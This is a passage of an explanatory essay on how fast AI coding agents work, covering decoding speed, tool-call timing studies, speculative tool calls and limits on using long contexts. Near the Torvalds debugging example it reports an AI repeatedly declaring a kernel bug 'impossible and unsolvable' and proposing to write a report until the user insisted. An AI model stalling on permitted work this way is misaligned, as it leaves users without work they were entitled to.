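4. In place of the rejected token it puts the large model's own choice. If all four were right, the same pass supplies a fifth.

Suppose that the draft is "the tests now pass", with one token to a word, and the large model would have written "the tests still fail". The software keeps "the tests", replaces "now" with "still" and discards "pass". One pass of the large model has produced three tokens, and they are the same three that it would have written alone. (When a model picks its words partly at random, a somewhat more elaborate rule for accepting tokens preserves the probabilities.)

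Let a be the chance that the large model accepts a drafted token, given that it accepted the ones before, and let g be the number of drafted tokens. Every pass yields at least one token. It yields a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on up to a^g. The expected number of tokens per pass is the sum:

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and g = 4, this is (1 − 0.328) ÷ 0.2, or 3.4 tokens.

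Drafting also takes time. If the small model takes 5% as long to draft a token as the large model takes for a pass, four tokens add 20%, and the net gain is 3.4 ÷ 1.2 = 2.8. Longer drafts soon stop helping. At a = 0.8, the average can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 tokens a pass, however long the draft, and a draft of 16 tokens would give a lower net gain than one of four.

The gain depends on how predictable the text is. Closing brackets and repeated variable names are easy to guess, but the small model may well be wrong when the agent is choosing which file to open. At an acceptance rate of a = 0.5, four drafted tokens yield only 1.9 tokens per pass, or 1.6 after accounting for the time spent drafting. Multiplying a published speed such as 750 by 2.8 could count the gain twice, because a provider that uses the technique will already have included it in the published speed.

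### Writing without a fixed order

Diffusion language models generate a block of tokens together instead of one token at a time. They start with blank or scrambled tokens and revise the whole block in several passes, finalizing many tokens in each. For illustration, a model that finishes a block of 256 tokens in 16 passes averages 16 tokens per pass. The passes still have to follow one another, because each works on the result of the last, but there are far fewer passes than tokens.

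Tokens that a diffusion model chooses in the same pass can be inconsistent, because it chooses each one without accounting for the others. A model filling two blanks with the name of an American city might assign high probability to both "New York" and "Los Angeles", fill both blanks at once and produce "New Angeles". Another pass can correct this but slows generation. This tradeoff between speed and quality is worst where each word depends closely on the one before it.

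Diffusion models are fast. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Mercury 2, a diffusion model from Inception, as the fastest model at 939 tokens a second. The second fastest ran at 436. None of the four fastest models was among those it ranked highest for intelligence. In September, Ganglani's *Mercury 2.5 770 tok/s Benchmark* (2026) put the successor, Mercury 2.5, at about 780. GPT-5.6 Sol on wafers gets close to that, and it was among the models that Artificial Analysis ranked highest for intelligence. Conventional models can therefore reach similar speeds for now, though diffusion may offer them more cheaply.

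### The speeds people get in late 2026

Most users of the leading models still get something near Erdil's 50 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives 45 to 49 for that model, which OpenAI released in September and has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 55 to 69 for Claude Fable 5.1, depending on how much reasoning the user asks for. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5.

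Customers can pay more for a moderate increase in speed. Opus 5 has a fast mode that runs at roughly 2.5 times the standard speed, which would be about 130 tokens a second. Vercel, which routes requests to many providers, lists the fast version of GPT-6 Astra at 84 tokens a second and $100 per million output tokens. The standard version costs $50, so customers pay double for about 1.8 times the speed.

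| Model and service | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 45–49 |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55–69 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast | 84 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 |
| Mercury 2.5 (diffusion) | about 780 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one agent on a Nvidia rack | 848 |

Ultrafast began in August as a preview for selected customers. OpenAI expanded access when it launched GPT-6.2 in November, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. The sensible default is still 50 for estimates about an ordinary coding agent, but estimates of what a well-funded user could get should start from 750.

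### Putting the model and the person on one scale

If each token carries about four bits, a model that writes 50 tokens per second produces 200 bits per second, 20 times the typist's 10. At 750 tokens per second, it produces 3,000 bits per second, which is 300 times the typist's rate and already in the kilobit range that Zheng and Meister expected of future machines.

The amount of text a model needs for a task varies widely, and the bit rate ignores this. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra on its set of test tasks at five levels of effort:

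| Effort | Output tokens for the whole set | Minutes per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 43 |
| Medium | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 52 |
| High | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 55 |
| Extra high | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 55 |
| Maximum | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 57 |

The model writes at nearly the same speed in all five rows, so the bit rate alone doesn't show how much longer it takes at higher effort. At maximum effort, it produces five times as many tokens as at low effort, takes six times as long, and scores 57 instead of 43.

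Much of this text is reasoning that comes before the answer or the tool call. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, such reasoning made up between 46% and 68% of what Gemma wrote in its reasoning mode. At least some of it is useful, and an agent that writes more in each step may well finish sooner. On one set of data-analysis tasks, Gemma needed 18 steps on average with reasoning and 109 without. Without reasoning, it attempted 2,757 file edits, and 95% of them failed.

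The two bit rates also measure different things. Zheng and Meister count only choices that affect the outcome of the task, while the 200 bits include every word of the model's deliberation. Suppose an agent writes 500 tokens to settle on one command out of 1,000 plausible ones. The command carries 10 bits and took 10 seconds, so the rate is one bit per second, a tenth of the typist's. A programmer who thinks for a minute before typing a command has an even lower rate, because the 10 bits per second describe a person at a fluent, practised task, unlike most programming.

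The ratio of 20 needs a correction for the amount of text when judging speed on a real task. In the invented example, the programmer thinks, reads and types for 3,240 seconds, which is 32,400 bits at 10 bits per second. The agent's 20,000 tokens are 80,000 bits, or about 2.5 times as many. Dividing 20 by 2.5 gives 8, and the agent's 400 seconds of writing are indeed about an eighth of the programmer's time. With real data, one would skip the bits and divide the number of tokens the agent writes by its speed in tokens per second to get its writing time.

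### The running example at higher speeds

The table shows timings for the invented task at several writing speeds, with overhead fixed at 100 seconds and tests and builds at 360 seconds.

| Tokens per second | Writing | Total | Speedup over the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 s | 860 s | 4.2 |
| 130 | 154 s | 614 s | 5.9 |
| 750 | 27 s | 487 s | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 2 s | 462 s | 7.8 |

A service like Ultrafast would raise the agent's speedup from 4.2 to 7.4. The agent would finish 1.8 times as fast as before, a much smaller gain than the 5.6 on GDPval, because writing originally took 47% of its time, compared with 88% on GDPval. Dally's 10,000 tokens a second would save only another 25 seconds, because at 750 tokens a second writing already takes only about 5% of the agent's time, while the tests and builds take 74%.

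## Timing the tools the agent waits for

The 360 seconds of tests and builds in the invented task are an assumption. The best evidence on how long tools take in real work comes from Zhu and colleagues, at the University of Washington and two Chinese universities. They collected logs from about 4,300 sessions of their own day-to-day work with Claude Code and Codex, which by default log every session and time-stamp each message, tool call and result. The logs contain 357,000 runs of the model and 430,000 tool calls. They used the time stamps to work out how long the model was generating, how long tools were running, and how long the agent was waiting for its user.

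A request lasts from the user's message to the agent's final answer. Of the total time across all requests, tools took 59.8% and generation took 41.0%. These add up to slightly more than 100% because a tool sometimes runs while the model is still writing.

### The typical request and the average one

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 38 s | 4.3 min |
| Generation | 29 s | 1.7 min |
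| Tools | 0.3 s | 2.5 min |

The medians in the table don't add up because each may come from a different request. But they show that a typical request spends almost all its time on generation, while tools account for more than half of the mean request time. The difference comes from a few very slow tool calls. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls and 85% of tool time.

At the measured mean of 18.4 seconds per call, a hundred calls take 1,840 seconds. Four of them take about six and a half minutes each, together 85% of the total, and the other 96 average less than 3 seconds. Making the four slow calls twice as fast would save 42% of the tool time, compared with 15% from making the other 96 instantaneous.

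If the model were infinitely fast, a request with the median generation time of 28.8 seconds and the median tool time of 0.3 seconds would finish in 0.3 seconds, nearly 100 times as fast. But tools account for 59.8% of the total time across all requests, so the total would shrink by a factor of only 1/0.598, or 1.7. Developers would still have waited about 1,660 of the 2,783 hours they spent waiting for responses. Most of their requests would have finished almost at once, and the few with a slow build or experiment would have taken up nearly all the remaining hours.

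The factor of 1.7 depends on what is counted as generation time and as tool calls. Generation time includes the wait for the first token, which Zhu and colleagues put at about 3.1 seconds per step for Codex. The median Codex step produced 184 tokens at about 61 a second, which takes 3 seconds, so producing them instantly would remove only about half of the model's time in such a step. (The invented task's overhead of 2.5 seconds per step is therefore realistic.) On the other hand, the logs record handing work to a second agent as a tool call, and a faster model would shorten that too. Questions to the user also count as tool calls and can last for minutes.

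The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, now covers 665,000 runs of the model, nearly twice as many, and the split has hardly changed, at 61.0% for tools and 37.7% for generation. In the larger dataset, Claude's median times were 27 milliseconds to read a file, 75 to edit one and 329 to run a shell command. But shell commands ranged from milliseconds to minutes, so a tool's name is a poor guide to how long a call will take. Both datasets come from people who build and test computer systems for research, and developers elsewhere may run fewer long experiments.

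Over whole sessions, the agent spent 92.3% of the time waiting for its user, 4.8% on tools and 3.3% generating. An infinitely fast model would have shortened the sessions by about 3%. The user's share is a poor measure of how long people take to check an agent's work, because the user might have been reading the result, sitting in a meeting or asleep. The median wait was 1.4 minutes, but one session in a hundred stayed open for more than eight days. When Zhu and colleagues capped each wait at an hour, the user's share fell to 64.3% and generation rose to 14.5%.

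### Why tools take 4% of the time in one study and 73% in another

Several other studies have timed agents under more controlled conditions. *ETA* (Mitra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used simulated customer service for airlines and shops. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed Claude Code on 144 repairs to open-source programs, some with Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 as the model and some with GLM-4.7-Flash. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) timed three open-source agents on coding, command-line and research tasks. *Demystifying Delays in Reasoning* (Qi, Abhyankar and Zhang) describes a small pilot that timed ten research tasks that depended on web searches.

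| Source | Work | Tools' share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mitra and colleagues | Simulated customer service | 4.1% |
| *SPORK* | Simulated customer service | 16% |
| *SPORK* | Web research, two benchmarks | 19% and 37% |
| Park and colleagues | Coding, command line, research | 13–48% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Repairs to programs, two models | 20% and 35% |
| *TomasuLLM* | Coding, two benchmarks | 35% and 40% |
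| Qi and colleagues | Web research, two agents | 50% and 73% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Developers' daily work | 60% |

Some of this range comes from differences between tasks. Looking up a customer's order is quick, but web pages can be very slow. In the web-browsing benchmark that *SPORK* used, the median tool call took 1.2 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. Tasks within a single benchmark also differ. In the repair tasks that Zheng and colleagues studied, tools took from 0% to 86% of the time.

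The speed of the model matters at least as much. Mitra and colleagues' server produced about 20 tokens a second. An average step had about 760 tokens and lasted 40 seconds, including 1.6 seconds of tool time. At 750 tokens a second, generating the tokens would take about one second, and the same tool time would be over 60% of the step. Differences in hardware may also help explain why *SPORK* measured a share of time for tools four times as high with the same model, benchmark and simulated delay of two seconds per call.

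Longer reasoning reduces the share of time spent on tools. If the model in Mitra and colleagues' test had needed only 100 tokens per step, it would have written for 5 seconds instead of 38, and tools would have taken about a quarter of the total time. Models also differ in how often they use tools. GLM reran failing tests so often that the reruns took 20.5% of its time, compared with 7.4% for Haiku.

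Finally, researchers count different things. Zheng and colleagues' 20% and 35% leave out the time needed to start the agent and the isolated environment it works in. Start-up took 31% to 48% of the total time, and including it raises the share for everything other than the model to 55% to 60%. Their percentages are also averages over tasks, while Zhu and colleagues added up hours, which gives long requests more weight. *JS²* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that requests to the model on a busy server spend more time queueing than decoding. Researchers who count the queue as model time will then report a low share for tools.

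For these reasons, a share of time measured in one study is a poor estimate for another task. It is safer to time the tools in seconds and add the model's time on the service being used.

### Making fewer, larger requests for tools

The simplest remedy is to make several calls at once. Suppose an agent needs three web searches that take 4, 6 and 10 seconds. Running them at the same time cuts the total wait from 20 seconds to 10, the time of the longest search. The model also has to run only once to request them, instead of three times.

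This works only if the agent knows all three searches in advance, but the result of one call often determines the next. According to *SPORK*, only 15% to 25% of the calls in a web research benchmark and a coding benchmark could run in parallel with the call before them. The developers' agents in Zhu and colleagues' data averaged 1.2 tool calls per step, so they seldom made several at once. If a fifth of the tool time in the invented task ran in parallel with the rest, the agent would save 72 of its 860 seconds, and its speedup would rise from 4.2 to 4.6.

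An agent can also write one program that makes many calls. As an invented example, suppose it needs to find a setting somewhere in ten files. If it opens them one by one, the model has to run again after each. Each round might take 2.5 seconds of overhead, 2 seconds to write the request and 0.3 seconds to read the file, or 48 seconds for all ten. A program that searches all ten files might take 6 seconds to write, plus 2.5 seconds of overhead and 3 seconds of reading, or 11.5 seconds in total. Most of the saving comes from running the model fewer times, since the files take as long to read as before.

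However, the model gets no output until the program ends, so it has to specify in advance what to do with each file. A mistake in the program can waste the whole run. Zhu and colleagues recommend combining calls this way, but they didn't measure how much time it saves.

### Working while a call runs

Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Interaction Agents*, built an agent that keeps going while its tool calls run:

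1. The model gives each tool call a number and goes on reasoning or makes further calls.
2. Separate software runs the calls. If one call needs the result of another, such as a message that needs the recipient's address, the software holds it back until that result is ready.
3. When a result arrives, the software interrupts the model and adds the result to the record under its number.
4. If the model has nothing useful left to do, it pauses until the next result.

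The agent was designed for spoken conversation, and it also started work before the user had finished speaking. With large commercial models, it finished 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, with slightly lower accuracy. With two small models that the researchers trained to work this way, it finished 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast. A coding agent receives its request as finished text, so it would lose the part of the speedup that came from starting early.

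There is a simple limit on what this kind of overlap can save. Let s be the tools' share of the time, so that the model's share is 1 − s. Even with perfect overlap, the job takes as long as the longer of the two:

speedup from overlap ≤ 1 ÷ (the larger of s and 1 − s)

The limit is highest, at 2, when the tools and the model take equal time. For all of Zhu and colleagues' requests together, it is about 1.7. The limit doesn't apply when tool calls run in parallel with one another, because that shortens the tool time itself.

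An agent can come close to the limit only if it has enough other work to fill the wait. After starting the tests, it could write documentation while they run, but if its next step is to fix whatever fails, it has to wait for the results. Codex moves long-running commands into the background, so it can do other work if there is any.

### Starting a call before the model has decided

Even when the next step depends on the result of a tool call, software can start the call early by guessing what it will be. Processors do something similar when they execute instructions before they know whether the program will need them. *SPORK* does this without a second model:

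1. The model begins to reason about its next step.
2. After the first token, the software starts a second run of the same model on the same input and makes it write a tool call immediately. This run reuses the stored computation for the input, so it takes about 0.35 seconds instead of 1.6.
3. If the second run assigns a probability of at least 90% to its choice of tool, the software makes the call. If not, it tries again after the first run has reasoned further.
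4. The first run finishes reasoning and writes its own tool call. If the two calls match exactly, the result is already there or on its way. If they differ, the software discards the early result and makes the right call.

The model's guesses are more accurate about which tool it will call than about the call's arguments. On GAIA, a web research benchmark, the model named the right tool at the start of its reasoning 98% of the time, but got the complete call right only 7.6% of the time. The complete call was right 61% of the time after 80% of the reasoning, and 97.5% at the end. Acting on an early guess could let most of the tool's running time overlap with the reasoning, but the guess is usually wrong, and waiting for a reliable one leaves little reasoning to overlap with.

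The measured gains are modest. On GAIA, the median time fell from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds. The 95th percentile, the time that only one question in twenty exceeded, fell from 132 to 108 seconds. On questions that needed only quick lookups in Wikipedia, it fell by about 6%. With a simulated tool, the speedup rose from 1.09 at a delay of half a second to 1.18 at a delay of five seconds.

In Mitra and colleagues' setting, even perfect guessing would have saved little time. Tools took 4.1% of the total time, so hiding that time completely could speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.041), or 1.043. When they ran *SPORK*'s method on 155 tasks, the total time was 3% longer than without it, a difference within the experiment's noise.

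*ETA* found that shortening the model's reasoning could save more time. Tool results often arrived while the model was still working towards the call that the software had already made, and the reasoning after that point took 38.9% of the time. *ETA* therefore uses its guesses about the model's next call to decide when to end the reasoning. About every 50 tokens, the software checks whether the model would call a tool if it had to choose now, and which call it would make. Once three guesses in a row match the call already made and the result has arrived, the software ends the reasoning and lets the model write its call.

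The tasks then finished 1.33 times as fast, with 24% fewer tokens. On two other sets of tasks, the speedups over the strongest version of *SPORK* were 1.26 and 1.13 times. About a quarter of the 155 tasks became slower, in part because cutting the reasoning short can lead to extra steps. The model took the right action about as often as before, but no version completed more than 30 of the 155 tasks, so the test can't show whether a more capable agent would do worse. On a server running at 750 tokens a second, far less reasoning would remain to cut, and hiding the wait for tools would be worth more than 4%.

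### Why irreversible actions have to wait

Starting a call early on a wrong guess wastes a search if the call is a search, but sends money if it is a payment. Wrong guesses are common. Of the 827 calls that *ETA* started early, 17% differed from the call the model then made, and in another 15% the model made no call. In one task, five guesses in a row were to transfer the customer to a human agent, but each time the model finished reasoning and wrote the customer a message instead.

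*SPORK* therefore starts only calls that read information and change nothing. Hooper and colleagues let their agent prepare a call that changes something, but the software holds it until the user has finished speaking and the model has stopped revising its plan. The reasoning still overlaps with the wait.

Mitra and colleagues went further and made early calls that change things, including orders in a simulated trading account. The software takes a snapshot of the system, runs the early call on a separate copy, and keeps the changed copy only if the model's final call matches. This works for files and databases that the agent's owner controls, because software can copy and restore them. It doesn't work for sending an email to a colleague, because software can't undo the email once the colleague has read it.

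Reading can be irreversible too, because it tells the tool's provider what the agent was looking for. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tenant who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. An agent that guesses ahead might also look up eviction law and loan rates, and the companies that answer those searches keep a record of them even if the agent never uses the results.

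To measure the leak, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to guess a sensitive fact about the user from the list of calls in 30 such tasks. It was right 44% of the time when the agent made only the calls it needed, and 97% when the agent also made calls it only thought it might need. Allowing only calls that read information left the rate at 97%. Rewording the sensitive parts of each call before sending it reduced the rate to 53%, but could make the search results less useful.

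### Waits that engineering can shorten and waits that it cannot

Some of the slow calls that take most of the tool time can be shortened more than others. Engineers can speed up a test suite by splitting it over more machines or running only the tests that a change could affect. Start-up times can also be shortened. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, most of the start-up time went on preparing files for the isolated environment, which is unrelated to the repair itself. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues found that 19% of the time between a tool call and its result went on something other than running the tool. They suspect that the longest of these delays came from waiting for approval of commands. Jeff Dean had this kind of delay in mind when he called for a redesign of tools.

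Other waits depend on processes outside the software. Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots*, points out that faster decoding does not speed up a reboot, a queue for test machines or an online service that limits how often it can be called. A cell culture that takes three days to grow will do so whether a person or an agent planned the experiment. More chips can shorten the training of a new AI model, but the updates to its weights have to run in sequence because each starts from the result of the previous one.

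The "18 boots" in Nakamura's title refer to a bug that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, tracked down with an AI in August 2026. According to It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug*, the bug was in the driver for an Intel graphics card and made the login screen restart endlessly. Finding it took 18 boots of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and 24 patches that added debugging code. The fix replaced one rounding function with another on a single line. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Endures A Debug Session From Hell, 'Enormously Helped' By AI* (2026) gives the same counts.

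In the note that accompanied the fix, which Willison (2026) quotes, Torvalds wrote that the AI did "much of the grunt-work", adding debugging code and analysing the output. He said it also declared several times that the problem was "impossible and unsolvable" and proposed to write a report instead, but carried on when he insisted.

When the wait for each test is fixed, an agent can save more time by choosing better experiments than by thinking faster. Suppose, using invented figures, that booting and trying to reproduce the bug took 3 minutes per round, and that the AI needed another 2 minutes to analyse the output and prepare the next patch. The 18 rounds would take 90 minutes. An AI that worked ten times as fast would save about 32 minutes, and an infinitely fast one would still need 54 minutes for the boots. An AI that worked no faster but chose its debugging code well enough to find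 the bug in 9 boots would finish in 45 minutes.

### The running example with overlapping tools

If the agent in the invented task can do other work during half of the 360 seconds of tests and builds, it saves 180 of its 860 seconds:

860 − 180 = 680 seconds, and 3,600 ÷ 680 = 5.3

The speedup over the programmer rises from 4.2 to 5.3. The agent could save the same amount of time by running the two halves of the tests in parallel, but a programmer with the same tools could do so too, which would reduce the speedup to 5.0.

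A faster model leaves less work to do during the tests. At 750 tokens a second, the writing and overhead together take 127 seconds, so the agent doesn't have enough work to fill 180 seconds of waiting. Even if all its work overlapped with the tests, the agent would still need the full 360 seconds, which gives the ceiling of 10 from Amdahl's law.

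## Checking how much of the context the model can use

The timings so far assume that the agent makes good use of everything in its record. After 40 steps, that record holds tens of thousands of tokens, and misreading any of them can lead to extra steps. A model may not be able to use all the text that fits in its context window, and calling the window a working memory hides this problem.

### How a model looks back at earlier text

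A language model uses earlier text through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, it gives every earlier position a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of what those positions contain. If the model is about to write the name of a function, most of the weight might go to the line that defines the function, and a little to other lines that resemble it. Each layer has several units that do this, called attention heads, and each head computes its own weights.

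A model can attend to everything in its context window each time it generates a token, so it can't lose a phone number there the way a person forgets one. If it still gets the number wrong, it either attended to the wrong part of the context or used the right part incorrectly.

### Mistaking one letter for its neighbour

To find out which of these happens, Dongyu Gong of Yale University used the n-back task in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*. The subject sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. In 2-back, the last T in K, T, R, T is a match, but the last T in T, K, R, T is not, because the earlier T is three places back. Psychologists call such a near miss a lure.

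Gong gave the task to 15 models with between 70 million and 14 billion weights. The prompt contained three solved examples and the correct answers to all earlier letters, so a model's own mistakes could not mislead it. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the answers separate matches from non-matches:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true matches that the model reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it reports as matches. The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a score of 0.

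| n | Median d′ | Equivalent hits and false alarms, if both errors are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 90% and 10% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 68% and 32% |
| 6 | 0.52 | 60% and 40% |

Size helped less as the task got harder. The largest model scored 4.28 on 1-back but only 1.15 on 6-back. In 2-back, the median model wrongly answered "match" to 79% of lures that were one place off, but to only 4% of other non-matches.

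### Finding the right item and misreading it

One explanation is that attention is too blurred to pick out a single position, so the model reads the neighbouring letter instead. The other is interference, where the model finds the right letter but mixes the content of similar letters into its decision.

When models missed a true match, the attention heads that contributed most to the task had usually attended to the right letter. They attended elsewhere on only 16% of misses at two back, and on 7% and 8% at three and four back. These heads attend to places where the current letter has appeared before, so on a lure they attend to the lure. To answer correctly, the model must also take into account how far back that place is. The models had computed this distance but made little use of it: a simple classifier that Gong trained on their internal activity could detect it, and at two back recognised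 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches.

Gong then changed the models' internal activity directly. Sharpening the attention of the most important heads raised d′ by a median of 0.05. Halving the information about which letter stood at each earlier position, except the correct one, raised it by 0.60. Removing an equal amount of random information had no effect. With the competing letters weakened, the largest model's score at three back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than its unaided score at two back. This isn't a practical fix, because it requires knowing in advance which letter matters, but it is good evidence for interference.

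It is much less certain how far this applies to a coding agent in late 2026. The newest of the 15 models date from 2024, and all of them had to answer immediately with a single symbol. An agent can first write down "the letter two back was K" and then compare it with the current letter. The limit is also not built into the design these models share. Gong trained tiny two-layer models on n-back alone, and most versions showed no decline up to six back.

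An older objection to n-back tests of language models is that low scores may reflect a misunderstanding of the task rather than limited memory. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) found that weak models told to do 2-back consistently did 1-back instead. Middling models, including GPT-3.5, started correctly and then drifted towards the easier task. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, understood the task and wrote out the letter it was comparing each time. After worked examples of increasing difficulty, it named the right letter about 80% of the time at eight and nine back, and 72% at ten.

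The objection clearly holds for some tests. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used positions on a grid instead of letters, and the models' answers on the 2-back and 3-back tests fitted the 1-back task best. Gong checked for the same problem and found that answers fitted a different task in only 14 of 90 combinations of model and n, all with small models and n of four or more. The case for interference rests on 2-back to 4-back tests, so the objection leaves most of it intact, but the very low scores on 6-back tests are harder to interpret.

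### Old values and long lists of rules

An agent's record looks less like a row of letters than like a log in which the same items keep changing. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with lists of updates. A patient's blood pressure might be 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 on discharge, and the model has to give the latest value. In the main experiment, 46 such items each received between 3 and 400 updates. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates:

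accuracy ≈ a − b × log₂(updates)

Each doubling of the number of updates therefore lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. If b were 10, accuracy would fall ten points going from 4 updates to 8, and ten points going from 200 to 400. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same item. Telling the models to ignore the old values helped very little.

Larger models stayed accurate through more updates, and some still did fairly well at 400, but the advertised length of the context window made no significant difference. Input length did not explain the errors either. With the length held constant, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it tracked two items and less than 5% right when it tracked 46. Outdated values also impair people's recall, but beyond a certain point, adding more does little further harm. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found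 that in every model tested, early items disrupted memory for later ones more than later items disrupted memory for early ones, whereas people usually show the opposite pattern.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) measured the effects of context length and similar text separately in five small models. When neutral filler surrounded the fact the models needed, four of them stayed at least 97% accurate up to 4,000 tokens, and one of those four stayed that accurate up to 32,000. When the filler consisted of statements in the same form as that fact, accuracy fell to 11–21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

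Coding agents produce a lot of similar text. An agent that edits a file six times has several versions of the same function in its record, and eight test runs leave eight reports that may differ in only a few lines. A tool that returns only the failed tests, and not the hundreds that passed, would save little reading time, but it would leave the model with fewer near-duplicates to confuse.

Models also follow instructions less reliably when there are more of them. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaced one word with another. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When every word needed replacing, the number fell to 18 or 19.

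Accuracy of 95% per rule is a low standard when every rule matters. If errors were independent, the chance of applying 38 rules correctly once each would be 0.95^38, or 14%. With 80 rules it would be under 2%. Kutomanov's review of earlier work reports a similar result, in which five models almost never followed every rule in an answer when given 80. In IFScale, another test in the review, models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. With 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% and left out 160.

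These tests used small models or models from 2025 or earlier, and their exact numbers are probably out of date. Repeating the rules at the end of the input is an easy remedy. In one set of long conversations that Kutomanov describes, it added 22 percentage points to the share of requirements that were met.

### How far the newest models have come

The best model tested finds items in a text with accuracy that barely falls as the text gets longer. In the MRCR benchmark, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model must give the reply to one of them, such as the third of eight poems on the same subject. The benchmark therefore partly tests whether similar items interfere with retrieval. The first four results in the table come from AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, which repeats figures that Anthropic published, and the other two come from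 OpenAI.

| Model | Input length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 million tokens | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 million | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

At 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Doubling the length therefore lowered the older model's score by 18 points and the newer model's by 4. The input lengths in the first four rows differ slightly from those in the last two, but that difference is far too small to explain the rise from 37% to 96% among OpenAI's models.

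Tasks that require following a chain through the text are harder. GraphWalks gives the model a list of a network's connections. In one version, the model must find the points that are a given number of links from a starting point. According to Agentpedia, which reports figures from Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5's score on this version fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1. When the task was only to find the points that lead directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

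Length may not be the main difficulty. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over real networks, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% at 200,000 tokens and 60% at 922,000, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44% throughout. Neither change was statistically significant. GPT-5.6 Luna already failed more than half of the questions at the shortest length, so a shorter input would not have helped much. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that leading models did well on several simple tasks but much worse as the tasks got harder.

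Models do worst on tasks whose answer appears nowhere in the text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani et al., 2026) gave models long lists of changes and asked for the final state, such as which cup hides a ball after many swaps. At 512,000 tokens, leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, recalled facts nearly perfectly but were often no better than a naive guess at tracking cups, piles of coins and market orders. Some models tested at shorter lengths lost up to 80% of their score between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

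The rules of the test partly explain this. Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code and gave reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens to think. If each swap takes 10 tokens to describe, the input holds about 51,000 swaps. Writing down the new position after each one, also in 10 tokens, would take 512,000 tokens, or nearly three hours at 50 tokens a second. On tasks like this, how much of the context a model can use therefore depends on how many tokens it can decode.

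An agent would write a short program and get the answer almost immediately. That works for questions about cups and coins, but there may be no such program for working out what a client has agreed to over 300 emails. None of these harder tests included GPT-6 Astra, so they provide little evidence about whether its gains on MRCR carry over to harder tasks.

### What agents do when the window fills

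In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the context grew by about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens per step on average. It was compacted at least once in 9.7% of sessions (4.5% for Claude Code and 18.4% for Codex, which had a shorter window). Sessions with any compaction had 3.7 on average, and most compactions happened while the agent was still working on a request.

OpenAI notes that a compaction summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed or how a component behaves. An agent that no longer has a record of why a fix failed may try it again. After several compactions, the summary is also based on earlier summaries, so a detail that one of them left out is lost to later ones. But a good summary removes old versions and outdated test reports, which may reduce interference.

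An agent can also keep notes in a file. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced this for GPT-6 Astra in Codex as an experimental feature that would soon become the default. Notes avoid repeated summarising, but the agent has to decide what to write before it knows what will matter, and an old note may no longer be true. How much notes help depends on the model. When Anthropic had its models play the card game Slay the Spire, access to files for notes improved Claude Fable 5's play three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

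The same Codex feature keeps earlier context windows searchable, so the agent can still find a test result that isn't in the notes. But it has to suspect that the result exists and use a step to search for it. A search for "test failed" may return twenty similar reports, which the agent again has to tell apart.

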